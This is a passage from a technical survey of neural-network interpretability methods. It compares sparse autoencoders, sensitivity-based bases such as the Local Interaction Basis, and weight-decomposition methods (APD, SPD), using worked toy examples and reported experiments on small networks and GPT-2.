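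In another case, the network uses a curve but divides it differently than an autoencoder does. The curve runs through ten dimensions, and the autoencoder covers it with 500 features, each for a short stretch. Later layers use only 100 directions, which divide the curve coarsely in most places and finely where the details matter. Both sets describe the activations, and we can't tell from the activations alone which set the later layers use.

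In the simplest case, a network represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four features can assign one to each kind of object, such as "red square", so that only one is active at a time. With separate features for colour and shape, two are active. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the combined ones. But if a layer represents three colours and three shapes at once, in every combination, the combined features need 3 × 3 = 9 active units and the separate ones need only 3 + 3 = 6, so training favours the separate ones. In both cases, the number of active features determines which kind training favours, regardless of what later layers read.

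The last case is a layer that computes x². The critics use ten neurons, but three are enough for the whole numbers from 0 to 3. Let a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1) and c = ReLU(x − 2), and let the next layer compute a + 2b + 2c.

| x | Activations (a, b, c) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 9 |

The next layer responds only to the direction (1, 2, 2). Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, and the first one it finds here is (1, 0.74, 0.33), about 36 degrees from (1, 2, 2). In a network this small, we could find the useful direction by looking at the weights. But the critics also describe a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons. The functions have to share neurons, which makes the one useful direction for each hard to find.

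### Replies to the argument

Researchers can test a feature after finding it by changing it and checking the output. This exposes directions with no effect, such as the day in the ticket network, but it doesn't help much with the first curve. Replacing the segment around (1, 1) with the one around (3, 9) changes the sum from 2 to 12, as it should if the segments were features. The critics add that a direction close to the right one would also have roughly the right effect.

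A more radical reply is that the mismatch doesn't matter. Red squares and red circles together cover everything red, so anyone who knows how both affect later layers also knows how red does. If people can understand the combined features, they may be worth having even if the network divides things up differently. Critics answer that the same argument would justify using single neurons, which describe the activations without any error. A list of neurons isn't enough, because most of the work is in piecing the model's units together from them. This answer is good for someone who wants to know the mechanism, but weaker for someone who only wants to know which concepts a layer represents.

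The critics concede that their cases don't prove that activation-based methods must fail, and it is unclear how closely trained networks resemble those cases. Experiments on networks with random weights provide some evidence about this. Researchers often score an autoencoder's features automatically. One language model describes a feature from the inputs that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores are similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so its interpretable features must come in large part from the text it processes. A good score on a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the feature belongs to the model rather than to the text.

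As remedies, the critics suggest drawing on information from several layers, or decomposing the weights directly.

### Variance and sensitivity

Suppose a layer has two activations, h1 with a variance of 100 and h2 with a variance of 1, and the output is y = h2. PCA ranks h1 first because it accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance. An autoencoder that could keep only one activation would also keep h1. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each activation, ranks h2 first.

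| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 1 |
| Gradient of the output | 0 | 1 |
| Mean squared error in the activations after mean ablation | 100 | 1 |
| Mean squared error in the output after mean ablation | 0 | 1 |

The gradient also solves the x² case, where it equals (1, 2, 2) on every input. But a large gradient isn't enough to make a direction important, because the activation along that direction also has to vary across inputs. In the ticket network's side layer, for example, the price is most sensitive to the activation q, which is 0 on every order and so contributes nothing.

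GPT-2 Small contains a real counterpart of h1. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) examined the direction of greatest variance before layer 10. This direction mainly separates the first position in a text from all the others. At the other positions, they replaced the value along this direction with values from other texts. The KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities, which is 0 when the two are identical, was only 0.01. Every other direction among the thirty with the most variance had a larger effect.

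More generally, the size of a change to the activations poorly predicts its effect. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) shifted the activations of language models in random directions and measured the change in loss, the models' prediction error. The size of the shift correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and the effects of shifts in different directions could differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct activations penalizes all errors of the same size equally, regardless of their effect on the loss.

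Olmo and colleagues also found that, from layer 3 of GPT-2 onward, the loss was more sensitive to a small step toward another real activation vector than to a step in a random direction. They take this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive along its feature directions. The inference depends on the assumption that the difference between two real activation vectors is a combination of features, which is plausible but is part of what needs to be established.

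### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, construct a set of directions from both variance and sensitivity. They begin at the last layer, where they use the PCA directions, and work backward. In each earlier layer they take these steps:

1. They subtract the average activations, rotate to the PCA directions and drop those along which the activations hardly vary.
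2. They rescale the remaining directions so that each has a variance of 1.
3. For each input, they calculate the Jacobian J, a matrix of the rates at which each feature in the next layer changes with each direction in this one.
4. They average over the inputs to get M = E[JᵀJ]. For a direction v of length 1, the number vᵀMv is the next layer's average squared response to a small step along v.
5. They take the eigenvectors of M as the new directions. The first is the direction with the greatest response, the next has the greatest response among those perpendicular to it, and so on. They drop directions with almost no response and multiply each of the others by the square root of its response.

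These eigenvectors are also the right singular vectors of the matrix made by stacking the Jacobians for all inputs.

In the example with variances of 100 and 1, rescaling replaces h1 with u1 = h1/10. The output is still h2, so M has a 1 in the place for h2 and zeros elsewhere, and only h2 survives. The rescaling makes a difference if the output is 0.2·h1 + h2, which equals 2·u1 + h2. Now

M = [[4, 2], [2, 1]],

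with eigenvalues 5 and 0. The one surviving direction is (2, 1), and the feature along it is the output itself. Per unit, the output is five times less sensitive to h1 than to h2, but h1 varies ten times as much and so counts for twice as much.

The method would also reject the diagonal direction in the ticket network's side layer. That direction passed the swap test because it combined an inert activation, p, with a dormant one, q. Step 1 removes q because it never varies, and step 5 removes p because nothing responds to it, so no direction is left.

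Bushnaq and colleagues compared the basis with PCA alone. They also wanted features that interact sparsely, so they counted how many connections between features in neighbouring layers each model needed to maintain its performance.

The researchers started with five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a good feature should contain mostly one frequency. In a middle layer, 14 PCA features across the five networks seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 features in the new basis. The new basis did not reliably give purer features. Among the top ten features in each layer, 74 in the new basis were more than 90 per cent one frequency, compared with 68 for PCA, and the whole difference came from one network. The new basis needed fewer connections than PCA through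 the attention layer in all five networks, but through the MLP layer in only three.

The clearest success came from small networks that sort CIFAR-10 images into six animal and four vehicle categories. The new basis always needed fewer connections than PCA, and 25 between each pair of layers were enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of full accuracy. It also isolated one direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, a distinction that PCA spread over several directions. In the last layer, this direction ranked a random animal and a random vehicle in the correct order 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent for the network's output. When the researchers set the direction to its average value for the image's true group, accuracy on the ten categories rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This change gives the network part of the answer, so it should improve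 accuracy, but only if later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method does not achieve its goal on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked the position in the text, and most others were no easier to interpret than PCA directions. The researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they regard as a fairly large increase, and the new basis had only a slight, noisy advantage. It did better on a much smaller model trained on children's stories, possibly because they were able to use more data there. They suspect the method failed because it assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models keep features in superposition, no set of perpendicular directions can include them all.

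### Dictionaries trained on downstream effects

Sparse autoencoders don't rely on that assumption, since they can learn many more directions than a layer has dimensions. Several groups have therefore kept this large dictionary of directions and changed what it learns from.

Braun and colleagues changed the objective. If a is the layer's activation vector, â the autoencoder's reconstruction and S the sparsity penalty, a standard autoencoder minimises

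‖a − â‖² + S.

Their end-to-end autoencoder has no term for reconstruction. They insert â into the frozen model, run the remaining layers and compare the resulting output ŷ with the original output y:

KL(ŷ, y) + S.

A third version adds the squared differences between the original and new activations in all later layers. The table compares the three versions on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. The model's normal loss is 3.139. A token is a word or piece of a word.

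| Training objective | Features active per token | Features in use overall | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

So the standard autoencoder uses more than half of its active features to represent detail that the output doesn't require. Some of that detail concerns the high-variance direction before layer 10. In a plot of the features learned there, Braun and colleagues found a region where features pointed away from this direction. It contained 593 features from the standard autoencoder and 2 from the third version.

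However, when the researchers trained only to match the output, repeating the training from a different random start gave quite different features. The activations in later layers also departed much further from the original ones, which suggests that the reconstructed state produces the same output through different intermediate computations. Olmo and colleagues relay a similar suspicion from earlier work, that these features rely on states outside the model's normal range. Adding the later layers to the objective made the features stable across random starts and kept later activations close to the original ones. Reproducing the output therefore doesn't determine a set of features, even when the dictionary is sparse, and the intermediate states have to match too.

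Olmo and colleagues kept the reconstruction objective but changed which features may take part. Their starting point is an autoencoder that keeps the k most active features on each input and sets the rest to zero. They rank feature i by

zᵢ·(1 + β·|dᵢ · g|),

where zᵢ is its activation, dᵢ its direction, g the gradient of the loss and β a constant. If two features have activations of 10 and 1, and the loss has a slope of 0 along one and 1 along the other, the ordinary method prefers the first. With β = 100 the scores are 10 and 101, so the second wins.

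In GPT-2 Small, with 32 features active at a time, this reduced the share of features that were never active from 43 to 34 per cent. The researchers also added each feature's direction to the activations and measured how much more probable its associated words became. The average increase was over five times as large as with the ordinary method. Most of the gain came from having fewer features with no effect, and the strongest features were about as strong as before.

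Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, look for features with simple connections to one another. They train two autoencoders together, one on the input x of an MLP block and one on its output y, and minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²)·Σ|Jᵢⱼ|.

Here Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output feature i changes with input feature j, and λ sets the weight of this term. With about 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian would be too large to manage, but only k = 32 features are active on each side for any one token, so only 1,024 entries need to be calculated.

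In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the penalty made large Jacobian entries much rarer while making reconstruction only slightly worse, and the features scored about as well as ordinary ones for interpretability. Farnik and colleagues then repeated the training on a version of the model with random weights. The Jacobian was much sparser in the trained model, and the penalty also had a larger effect there. Jacobian sparsity therefore reflects something the model acquired in training, unlike the automatic scores.

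Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, train a dictionary on neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activations. In the simplest version, a neuron's contribution is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. If h1 = 10, h2 = 1 and the output is h2, the contributions are 0 and 1. They mostly use integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline input, such as a blank image, to the actual input. The contributions in a layer then add up to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and actual inputs.

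They applied the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier, and 50,000 photographs. For each photograph, they measured how much each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places) contributed to the score of the network's top answer. They then used an autoencoder to represent the positive contributions as combinations of a few recurring patterns, or modes, which captured 85 per cent of the variance in those contributions on average.

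To test whether the modes give control over the network, Melander and colleagues chose the modes most closely associated with a category and ablated the most prominent channels in those modes. For black widow spiders, ablating 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the spiders and barely affected other categories. Across all 1,000 categories, they needed to ablate fewer channels to eliminate a category when they used contributions instead of activations. This advantage is partly built in, because a contribution already estimates how much an ablation would lower the score.

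The method worked less well overall in a vision transformer and gave a less predictable result. In the deeper half of the network, ablating the channels most prominent in a category's activation modes harmed other categories more than the category itself. Strong activity on pictures of a category can evidently count against that category, and the activations alone don't show this. For language models, the researchers have so far measured only how long the contributions take to compute.

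These methods handle the constructed x² layer better than the constructed coloured shapes. For the x² layer, an autoencoder trained to match the output needs only the one direction that the next layer reads. Combined and separate features for the coloured shapes both reproduce the output perfectly. End-to-end training still favours the combined features because fewer of them are active.

Penalising connections doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the next layer has features for red, blue, square and circle. Across all four kinds of object, the combined features need eight connections to these and the separate features need four. But on any single object, both need two. "Red square" connects to red and to square, while the separate features for red and for square each connect to one. A Jacobian autoencoder adds up connections one input at a time, so its penalty doesn't favour the separate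 features. The curve has the same problem, because one segment at a time is enough to produce the right sum. The critics doubted that any public method in its basic form could handle all four cases.

### Limits of gradients

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change and may not predict the effect of a large one. Farnik and colleagues checked this by subtracting 1 from single input features, whose typical value was 2.5. For 97.7 per cent of input-output feature pairs, the output changed by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicted. The test covers one MLP block with the other features held fixed. The approximation is less reliable over the whole rest of a network. Olmo and colleagues found that gradients predicted changes in the loss better for small perturbations and in later layers.

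Gradients can miss a direction's effect when the output saturates. Suppose the output equals h until h reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At h = 3 the gradient is 0, but setting h to 0 lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients recover this effect by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline of 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3 and the contribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. This result depends on the baseline, and with a baseline of 2 the contribution would be 0.

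Averaging over inputs can hide rare uses of a direction. If the output has a slope of 10 along one direction on one input in 10,000 and a slope of 0 on all the others, the average squared response is 100/10,000 = 0.01. A direction with a slope of 0.1 on every input gets the same score. The Local Interaction Basis would keep both directions but rank them low, and if the sample contained none of the rare inputs, it would discard the first. Similarly, an analysis of orders placed earlier in the month would miss the surcharge for orders after the 24th.

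Even with perfect measurements, sensitivity may identify a subspace without identifying the features in it. Suppose that, after rescaling, the next layer reads u1 and also 0.6·u1 + 0.8·u2. It reads along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which gives

M = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]].

The eigenvectors are (2, 1), with a response of 1.6, and (1, −2), with a response of 0.4. The first, which is the direction of greatest sensitivity, lies halfway between the two directions the next layer reads, and the second isn't one of them either. The calculation correctly shows that both dimensions matter, but it can't recover both of the directions the next layer reads, because it returns only perpendicular directions and those two aren't perpendicular.

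Gradients from single inputs contain more information than their average. If the network reads (1, 0) on some inputs and (0.6, 0.8) on others, each gradient points along one or the other, and a sparse dictionary trained on gradients or contributions could separate them. If it reads both on every input, only the separate rows of the Jacobian can distinguish them. Each row corresponds to one feature of the next layer, so using the rows requires already knowing that layer's correct features.

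## Tests on networks with known mechanisms: features from decomposed weights

Researchers can avoid relying on the next layer's features by starting with the weights. They first divide the weights into mechanisms, each needed for only a few inputs, and then count whatever a mechanism reads or writes as a feature.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) suggest defining a network's features as the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. On this view, the property is the feature's content, and the direction the mechanism reads is its vehicle. Their example is "cat or car", which would be a feature of every network if any function of the input could be a feature. Under their definition, it is a feature only of networks that have a mechanism dedicated to it.

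### What makes a good division

We can write all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers. A part is another list of the same length, and we combine parts by adding them entry by entry. Braun and colleagues look for parts that meet three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the parts sum to the network's weights.
- Minimality: as few parts as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
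- Simplicity: each part involves as few layers and directions as possible.

Together, these criteria are meant to give the shortest accurate description of what the network does on each input. Faithfulness keeps the parts from forming a different network with the same outputs, and simplicity keeps the whole network from counting as a single part.

The simplest part is a rank-one matrix, written U·Vᵀ. It reads the activations a along the direction V and writes the result, the number Vᵀa, along U. In the ticket network, the weights (3, 0) are a single part that reads the number of tickets. We could also write them as (3, 1) + (0, −1). For order A, with activations (2, 5), these two parts contribute 11 and −5. Removing either one changes the price, so this decomposition needs both, and the single part is more minimal. That part doesn't read the day, so the day is not a feature.

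The requirements also handle the constructed network that adds x and y when y always equals x², where an autoencoder may learn a separate feature for each segment of the curve. If part of the weights were used only for the segment around (1, 1), it would have to output zero at (2, 4) and (3, 9), because otherwise removing it would change the sums there. No direction in the plane is perpendicular to both of those vectors, so the weights can't be split this way. They remain a single part, and the feature they compute is x + y.

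The coloured shapes are harder. Suppose a layer stores red as 1 and blue as −1 on one axis, and square as 1 and circle as −1 on the other, and the next layer passes both numbers on. Every object needs both parts of the weights if we divide them into one part for colour and one for shape, but only one part if we divide them along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). For example, a red square lies at (1, 1), which has no component along the other diagonal. Minimality therefore favours "red square or blue circle" and "red circle or blue square" as features, even though later layers use colour and shape separately. The diagonal division loses this advantage if the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, because most objects then lie off the diagonals.

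### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun and colleagues introduced a method called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They choose a number of parts, P₁ to P_C, each as large as the whole network, and train them by repeating these steps:

1. They run the original network on an input x and estimate how much removing each part would change the output. The estimate, called an attribution, is A_c(x) = √(average over outputs o of (Σᵢ ∂f_o/∂θᵢ · P_c,ᵢ)²), where f_o is an output and θᵢ is a weight.
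2. They add up only the k parts with the largest attributions and run the network again with this sum as its weights.
3. They adjust the parts to reduce a weighted sum of three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. The minimality loss is the difference between the outputs of the two runs. The simplicity loss is Σ|λ|^p, where p is below 1 and the λ are the singular values of the active parts, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces in each matrix. If p is 0.5, one piece of size 2 adds 1.41 to the loss, while two pieces of size 1 add 2, so the loss is lower when the same total size is split into fewer pieces.

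These losses don't completely rule out false answers. Suppose someone trains a separate expert network for each task that the original can do, then adds a final part equal to the original weights minus all the experts' weights. The parts sum to the original weights and one expert is enough for any input, but the experts may be unrelated to the original mechanisms. Braun and colleagues therefore require that the output stay the same when any combination of the unneeded parts is completely or partly removed. The experts would generally fail this test. If we removed only the final part, the experts' weights would still be added together and would interfere with one another. APD doesn't check every combination during training and instead uses the attributions as an estimate.

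### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, put random removals into the training itself. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ.

There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate features in superposition.

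Every subcomponent has a causal importance g for each input. If g is 0, one can remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output, and if g is 1, one can't remove any. A value of 0.95 means that one can remove up to 5 per cent. During training, the researchers draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiply the subcomponent by the mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r.

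The mask m is always between g and 1. For example, if g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, m is 0.6. The output should stay the same for every possible set of random numbers.

Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so the researchers train a small network for each subcomponent to predict it. The only input to this small network is Vᵀa, the number that the subcomponent reads. They train the subcomponents and these predictors together on four losses:

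| Loss | What it penalises | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Keeps the parts tied to the original weights |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output with random masks in every layer | Stops g from being 0 everywhere |
| Layerwise stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output with random masks in one layer at a time | Gives a less noisy training signal |
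| Importance minimality | Sum of g^p over all subcomponents | Stops g from being 1 everywhere |

SPD fixed several problems with APD. Each APD part takes as much memory as the whole network, while an SPD subcomponent is only two vectors. APD users have to guess k, the number of active parts, and the results are very sensitive to that guess. SPD replaces k with a penalty on importance, and its results are less sensitive to that setting. It also removes parts and measures the effect, so it doesn't depend on gradients to estimate importance. APD's simplicity loss shrinks the parts, which conflicts with the requirement that they sum to the original weights. SPD doesn't need this loss because its subcomponents are already rank-one.

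The disadvantage is that decomposition splits a mechanism that spans several directions or layers into several subcomponents, which researchers must then group. In the toy tests, they knew which subcomponents belonged together.

A rank-one part can also contain more than one mechanism. Suppose one part detects cats, another detects cars, and both write to the same direction U. Their sum, U·(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ, is also rank-one. If cats and cars never appear together, the merged part is needed whenever one of the separate parts would have been, so minimality gives no reason to separate them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a constructed network where 64 small circuits could merge into eight parts this way, and adds a penalty on how often each part is needed.

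### Recovering features from superposition

To check a decomposition, researchers need a network whose mechanisms they already know. Both 2025 papers began with a small network that squeezes its inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

In one version of the network, five inputs share two dimensions, and in another, 40 inputs share ten. Each input is usually zero. When only one input is active, the network needs only the column of the weight matrix W that this input multiplies, because the ReLU removes most of the interference from the others. The expected mechanisms are therefore the columns of W, each of which maps one input to a direction in the smaller space.

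The table compares each column with the best-matching part. The direction score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. The size score is the length of the part's column divided by the length of the original column.

| Network | Method | Direction score | Size score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
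| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

These scores alone would not reveal unnecessary extra parts. But in the SPD run shown for the smaller network, 15 of the 20 subcomponents allowed shrank to almost nothing. The remaining five pick out five directions in a two-dimensional space, where standard matrix methods such as singular value decomposition could find at most two.

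Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, between the two steps. A dictionary trained on activations can divide even this layer into ever finer features as the dictionary grows. In the smaller network, SPD again had 20 subcomponents available and found two that summed to the identity matrix. As with the curve, a part of the matrix that handled only one of the five inputs would have to ignore the directions of the other four, which isn't possible in a plane. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this network.

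### More functions than neurons

Another test network has to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. On average, one input is active at a time. If each neuron computed one function, the network could compute only half of the functions, so the trained network spreads each function over several neurons.

APD found a part for each of the 100 functions. To test them, Braun and colleagues removed half of the parts at a time. The output usually changed little when they kept the parts for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those parts too. Some parts also helped compute a second function. How the functions were divided among the parts depended on how many active parts the researchers allowed per input. With an average of 1.28, some functions were spread over several parts, and with an average of 1, more parts combined two functions.

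Like APD, SPD found 100 subcomponents that each served one function in the matrix that leads into the neurons. In the matrix that leads out of them, however, it found 50 subcomponents that were mostly needed together on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as one large mechanism and think APD's division into 100 was a mistake caused by a poor choice of k.

They hadn't known in advance which answer was right, so for this matrix the test can't count as recovery of a known mechanism. However, the argument about the curve supports their interpretation. A part of the outgoing matrix that served only one function would have to output zero for the neuron activity patterns of the other 99. Those patterns generally span all 50 dimensions, leaving no direction for such a part to read. The incoming matrix reads from a 1,000-dimensional space, which has room for 100 separate reading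 directions.

SPD can also produce the same result as APD if the penalty on importance is too strong. The outgoing matrix then splits into about 100 parts, many of which also have small importances for other functions. If the penalty is too weak, a single function requires many subcomponents of the incoming matrix. Someone decomposing an unfamiliar network doesn't know the right number of parts, so they can't use it to choose the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that some importances reach 1 on most inputs, or inserting an identity matrix to see whether the method recovers it as one mechanism.

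We can write the same matrix as many different sums of rank-one pieces, so the 50 subcomponents of a large mechanism are not 50 separate features. Only the space that they read together is well defined. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists such mechanisms among the reasons why decompositions can differ, and says that even two runs from different random starts shouldn't be expected to give exactly the same subcomponents. Decompositions can also differ because training was incomplete or, more seriously, because the parts produce the right output in a way unrelated to the original computation.

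### Mechanisms across layers and in a transformer

Braun and colleagues also divided the 50 neurons between two consecutive layers. APD still found parts for the individual functions, now with weights in both layers, but more parts combined two functions than before. SPD found subcomponents for each function in both incoming matrices, and one large mechanism that included both outgoing matrices. SPD also worked on a network with three such layers and 102 functions, although the results for both networks depended on the random start. Each subcomponent belongs to only one matrix, so the evidence that subcomponents in different layers form one mechanism is that they are needed on the same inputs.

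In these tests, training produced the weights and the researchers inferred the mechanisms from the task. The mechanisms are more certain in a network whose weights Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. It approximates four trigonometric curves with ten neurons each, and control inputs switch the curves on and off. In the one APD run they show, chosen from many, APD assigned most weights to the right part but some to the wrong one. Some parts also contained weights that don't exist in the network and cancelled out when the parts were summed. Small changes in the settings made the results much worse. The researchers suspect this may be because the network was handwritten rather than trained.

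*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a transformer with two attention layers. A special marker appears at a random position in each sequence and again at the end, and the network must output the token that followed the first marker. The first layer must record, at that token's position, that it follows a marker. The second layer must use this information to locate the token and copy its identity to the final marker's position.

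Christensen and Smith decomposed the three matrices in each layer that determine where a position attends and what it copies. Five of the six matrices had a single subcomponent in use, needed mostly at the positions expected from the two steps. The matrix that copies the token's identity had 11, which they attribute to having to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The first step depends on position, since attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09 when they left out the token's positional information.

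They had to change SPD's importance predictor, which saw one word at a time, so that it could use the other words too. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for predicting "manager", but a predictor that sees each word alone may give both the same importance. They caution that the true mechanisms are difficult to establish even in such a small transformer, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

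*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, points out that researchers have not tested whether parameter decomposition can separate a circuit from interference from superposition in a network where they know the interference exactly.

### A gradient-based alternative

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead of weights. For each input, they take the network's output on another random input as a reference and calculate how a small change to each weight would alter the difference between the two outputs. They then learn a set of directions in weight space, a few of which are enough to approximate this gradient for any pair of inputs.

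On the network with five inputs in two dimensions, Chrisman and colleagues found one direction per input, with a reconstruction error of 19 per cent. On a network that computes weighted sums of ten inputs, the error was 6.4 per cent, and the directions recovered the weights in those sums well (r² = 0.92). On a network that squares five inputs, the directions again corresponded to the individual inputs, but the error was 32 per cent. They attribute much of this error to a setting that allowed less than one direction per input on average. Moving the network's weights along one direction mainly changed the corresponding output.

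These directions don't have to sum to the network's weights, and their signs are arbitrary. They describe how the network would respond to a small change in its weights, which is weaker evidence about what the network uses than the effect of removing a part completely. As with gradients of activations, an important part can have a small gradient if the network's response to it has levelled off.

### Duplicate and cancelling parts

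Causal importance gives a definite rule for redundant parts. Suppose parts A and B supply a and b, both equal to 1, and the output is y = max(a, b) = 1. With masks, the output is max(m_A, m_B). It is lowest when both masks have their smallest permitted values, g_A and g_B, so it stays at 1 under every permitted mask only if

max(g_A, g_B) = 1.

At least one importance must be 1. Minimality pushes the other to 0, but the rule doesn't determine which part to keep. Only one duplicate counts as used, even if the two are identical.

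In practice, SPD may keep both, because it predicts each importance only from what that part reads. Suppose the network also receives inputs on which only a or only b is 1:

| a, b | Smallest importances that preserve the output (g_A, g_B) | Importances if each predictor sees only its own part |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The predictor for A receives the same information in the first and last rows, so it must give the same output in both. A predictor with access to the whole network could drop one duplicate in the last row. So the number of duplicates counted as used depends partly on the predictor's design.

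When the contributions of two parts cancel, both parts must be kept. If y = a − b and a and b are both 1, the masked output is m_A − m_B, where m_A and m_B are the masks on parts A and B. This output must remain 0. Leaving A intact and reducing B's mask to its lowest permitted value, g_B, gives 1 − g_B, so g_B must be 1. Reversing the parts shows that g_A must also be 1. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* likewise counts both parts as important when they can be removed together but not separately.

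Training with random masks only approximates this rule. If both importances are 0, the mean squared error over random masks is 1/6 for both the duplicates and the cancelling pair. With a strong enough penalty on importance, dropping both parts could therefore give a lower total loss. The 2026 method reduces this risk by also searching for the masks that cause the largest error.

Whether cancelling parts count as used also depends on how we divide the weights. An earlier version of the ticket network computed a = 3·h1 + h2 and b = h2, then subtracted b from a to get the price. If one part writes the day to a and another writes it to b, both parts are needed. But a single rank-one part can write the day to both a and b, and removing any amount of that part leaves the price unchanged. Minimality favours this second division, under which the network doesn't use the day. Two cancelling parts in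 different matrices can't merge into one subcomponent, so both would count as used.

A backup that is dormant until another part fails raises a further problem. In the example from the study of backup heads, the output is q + (1 − q)·b, where q comes from the primary part and b from the backup. If both are normally 1, the masked output stays at 1 only if

(1 − g_P)·(1 − g_B) = 0,

where g_P is the importance of the primary part and g_B that of the backup. Either importance can be 1 while the other is 0. The rule may therefore keep the backup and drop the primary part, even though the backup contributes nothing in the intact network. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that, because of self-repair, a part can be causally important even though the output doesn't depend on it.

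This ambiguity arises only when the backup compensates fully. If the backup restores only 70 per cent of the loss, removing the primary part lowers the output from 1 to 0.7, so the primary part must have an importance of 1 and the backup can have 0. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair in language models was usually incomplete, and in those cases the rule would keep the primary part.

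## Decomposition of a whole language model's weights

Nobody has a list of the mechanisms in a language model, so researchers have to judge a decomposition of the model by how well its parts reproduce the model and by what happens when researchers remove some parts.

In 2025, Christensen and Smith made an early attempt to decompose GPT-2 Small, using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 rank-one parts, or subcomponents, in use. In the first MLP block, two of these were needed only for Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". Removing the directions for one athlete from the model's weights made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport, but had little effect on its prediction for the other athlete. The model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit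 had removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

Two sentences leave almost all of the weights unexplained. Christensen and Smith warn that training can turn these weights into computation that the model never performed. To make this harder, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, to decompose a whole language model over its ordinary training text. The model had four layers and 67 million weights. They decomposed 28 million of these, leaving out the table that converts tokens to vectors and back.

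### Lookup tables and worst-case removals

Their paper describes a decomposition that looks perfect but explains nothing. It has a separate part for every training text, with weights chosen so that the part alone gives the model's output on that text. As with the separate expert networks, one more part makes the parts sum to the model's weights. Each text then needs only one part, and removing all the others together leaves the output unchanged. But the parts are a lookup table, which someone could build without looking inside the model.

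Like the experts, the lookup table fails the requirement that the output survive every combination of complete and partial removals.

This requirement also lets explanations of single inputs combine. If the parts in set S₁ explain the output on x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂, a network containing both sets should still work on both inputs:

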